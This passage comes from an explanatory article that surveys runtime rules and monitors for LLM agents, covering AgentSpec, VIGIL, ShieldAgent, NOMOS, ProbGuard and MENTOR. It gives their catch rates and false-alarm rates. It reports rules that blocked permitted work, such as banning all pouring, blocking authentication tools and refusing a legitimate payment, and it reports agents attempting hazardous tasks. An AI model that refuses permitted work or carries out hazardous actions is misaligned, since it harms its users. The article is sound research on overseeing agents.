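Without rules, a simulated household robot carried out up to 79 per cent of hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard, but it carried out none when the rules were enforced. With the rules, its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. The rules were also tested on driving software that does not use a language model. In eight scenarios where the software had broken a traffic law, crashed or become stuck, they prevented the problem in every run. Evaluating a rule's condition took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds per run for the code agent and about 10 for the robot.

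The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results show what rules can do when the risks are known in advance. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules, which flagged 87 per cent of the risky code in cases the model had not seen and worked in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some of the model's rules were much too broad, such as one against dangerous spills that banned the robot from pouring anything, even water onto a houseplant.

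### Violations that depend on earlier calls

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared AgentSpec with their own system, VIGIL, on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. Many violations depended on the order of several calls. For example, an agent might use a file without first validating it, although each call looks harmless by itself. VIGIL keeps a record of the run and uses a logic solver to check each new call against that record.

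| System | Violations caught, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Language model judging the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |

AgentSpec did much better on two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation. It caught 97 per cent of violations on one and 93 per cent on the other.

Li and colleagues tested AgentSpec, a competitor, on the kind of violation their own system, VIGIL, targets. AgentSpec lets a rule's condition use the whole run so far, so differently written rules might have caught more violations. VIGIL also makes errors when a language model translates policies into rules. In one case, the translation dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk calendar changes, so the rule blocked a change to a single appointment.

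### Rules extracted from policy documents

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) describes a system that turns organisations' existing written policies into rules. A language model extracts the rules and writes them in linear temporal logic, the language of the water tank's specification. The system groups the rules by the action they concern and learns a weight for each rule from labelled or simulated runs. When an agent proposes an action, a second language-model agent retrieves the relevant rules and uses search and checking tools to find out which of their conditions hold.

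ShieldAgent then compares taking the action with not taking it. Each option's probability is proportional to e raised to the sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies. The system permits the action if

P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε

Suppose a purchase would break only the rule requiring the user's confirmation, and not buying would break no rules. If the two probabilities add up to one, their difference is −0.76 when the rule has weight 2 and −0.46 when it has weight 1. With ε = −0.5, ShieldAgent blocks the purchase in the first case and permits it in the second. The weights limit the harm from badly extracted rules, but they also let the system permit an action it has identified as breaking a rule.

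Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on about 3,000 recorded runs by web agents. It classified 90.4 per cent correctly when the violations came from attacks on the agent's memory, and 91.7 per cent when they came from altered web pages. It wrongly flagged 5.6 and 4.0 per cent of harmless runs, respectively. GPT-4o, given the policy and prompted for a verdict, classified 73 to 76 per cent correctly. ShieldAgent made about ten queries to GPT-4o per case and took 31 to 34 seconds, which is far slower than AgentSpec.

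ShieldAgent also checked a web agent's actions during its tasks and gave it feedback. The largest gain among six websites was on GitLab, a code-hosting site, where the share of completed tasks that followed the policy rose from 23 to 51 per cent.

Rule extraction can also produce rules that make an agent useless. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a language model had turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. A list of rules may leave an agent with no permitted action, unlike a shield that keeps a system in its safe set, which always leaves at least one.

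NOMOS checks each extracted rule against the list of available tools before using it. It repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the candidate rules for an airline's customer service and 13 per cent for a shop's. With the remaining rules in force, the share of state-changing calls, such as bookings, that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for the shop. The run-time checks took microseconds and required no language model.

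In a banking test without attacks, the rules lowered the share of completed tasks from 79.2 to 70.8 per cent, but with only 16 tasks, the drop could be due to chance. One rule allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or already paid, so it blocked a legitimate payment to a recipient whose account number appeared only on the bill.

Rules can either reduce or raise an agent's success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that simple hand-written checks can raise it by preventing wrong database changes that would make the task impossible to complete. Yu and colleagues report that four such checks raised GPT-4o mini's success on airline tasks from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent.

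### Predicting violations from past runs

Some violations are easier to prevent several steps in advance. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor, called Pro2Guard in its first version, that estimates whether an agent is heading towards a violation.

Developers first choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The system then counts how often one state followed another in past runs and builds a Markov chain, which is like an MDP without a choice of actions. It estimates the probability of moving from state i to state j as

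(n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

Here n_ij is the number of recorded moves from i to j, n_i is the total number of recorded moves from i, and k_i is the number of next states the developers consider possible from i. The added 1 keeps the estimated probability of every possible move above zero.

Suppose the robot left the kitchen 20 times with the stove on. It returned in time 18 times and stayed away too long twice. The estimated probability of a timely return is 19/22, or 0.86. If returning ends the danger, this is also the probability of staying safe. A monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would intervene, while one with a threshold of 0.7 would not.

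The monitor can end the task, or it can add a warning to the model's instructions and have the model plan again. The warning is not an override, because the model can ignore it. The table shows results for a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o mini.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
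| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn and plan again | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the model at 0.9 led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping it at 0.5. Stopping at 0.9 was the safest option, but the robot completed only about one task in ten.

In driving tests, the monitor warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. Some warnings came more than 38 seconds ahead, but only at a threshold of 0.7, where the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At 0.5, it raised false alarms in 75 per cent of the safe scenarios. At 0.3, it raised none, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation.

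Looking up a risk took less than 50 milliseconds for the household robot and about 100 for the driving software. But the researchers built each Markov chain from only 30 runs. By their own calculation, a household model needs at least 530 to estimate the risk to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. These monitors therefore lack the kind of statistical guarantee that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues obtain from samples. The calculation also assumes that the agent's next step depends only on its current state. If its earlier steps also matter, more runs will not correct the resulting error.

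*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports a separate test of ProbGuard on records of general language-model agents. Nobody had written safety facts for these agents like those about the stove, so the researchers used the agent's current activity as the state. They measured how often ProbGuard gave a bad run a higher risk than a good one, where guessing would score 0.5. ProbGuard scored between 0.53 and 0.72, even with the best of 20 settings for each data set. The researchers' own method scored higher on every data set where both were tested. Much of ProbGuard's success in its original tests therefore seems to depend on experts choosing the right facts.

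### False alarms and missed violations

Benchmarks can understate how troublesome false alarms would be in practice, because they contain many violations. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 runs break a rule. At the rates Li and colleagues measured, AgentSpec would catch 47 of those violations and flag 1,485 harmless runs. VIGIL would catch 96 and flag 990 harmless runs, so about nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

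Other work also found many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that caught most attacks but raised alarms in 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes rules learned from past failures of Claude Code, a coding agent. The rules reduced the share of abnormal runs from 69.0 to 26.7 per cent, but led to unnecessary refusals in 58 of 300 runs. The agent's completion rate on harmless tasks fell from 49 to 42 per cent.

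The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the tool call does. Confirming a permanent deletion takes the user a few seconds, while a deletion that the check misses can destroy their files. Asking before the agent reads each file would interrupt the user constantly and prevent little harm. Users might then switch the checks off, as Navy pilots did with their early ground-warning system.

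The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) suggests blocking severe violations that a rule can identify with high certainty and using probabilistic monitors for early warnings. None of the studies it covers compares ProbGuard's trade-off with that of strict enforcement on the same tasks, so there is little evidence about which prevents more harm for the same loss of completed tasks.

### What carries over from reinforcement learning

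Like a shield, a rule on tool calls works separately from the agent, so developers can enforce it without retraining the model or understanding how it reached its decision. In many cases the backup action is simply to stop, because a program, unlike an aircraft in flight, can often stop without causing harm. Stopping can still cause harm in some cases, such as when an agent is halfway through a database update.

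The proof of safety does not carry over, because developers can't compute a safe set without a model of the environment. Suppose an agent manages a household's money and must never miss a bill. The day before a bill is due, it moves the whole balance into a savings account that takes three days to release money. The transfer breaks no rule, but it makes missing the bill unavoidable. The drone faced the same problem after flying into cell 4A. Developers could add a rule against such transfers, but they would have to think of every similar case themselves.

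*MENTOR* (2026) recovers part of the earlier approach for tasks that follow a specified procedure. It treats the procedure as a game and uses the agent's current position in it to determine which calls are unsafe and which make progress, much like the strategy templates of Anand and colleagues. It then masks unsafe tool names and values by changing the probabilities of the model's next words so that the model does not write them.

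The game covers only what the procedure describes. *MENTOR* also relies on a second language model to turn the task description and the tools' written replies into structured events. If that model turns a reply into the wrong event, the shield may apply the rules for the wrong step.
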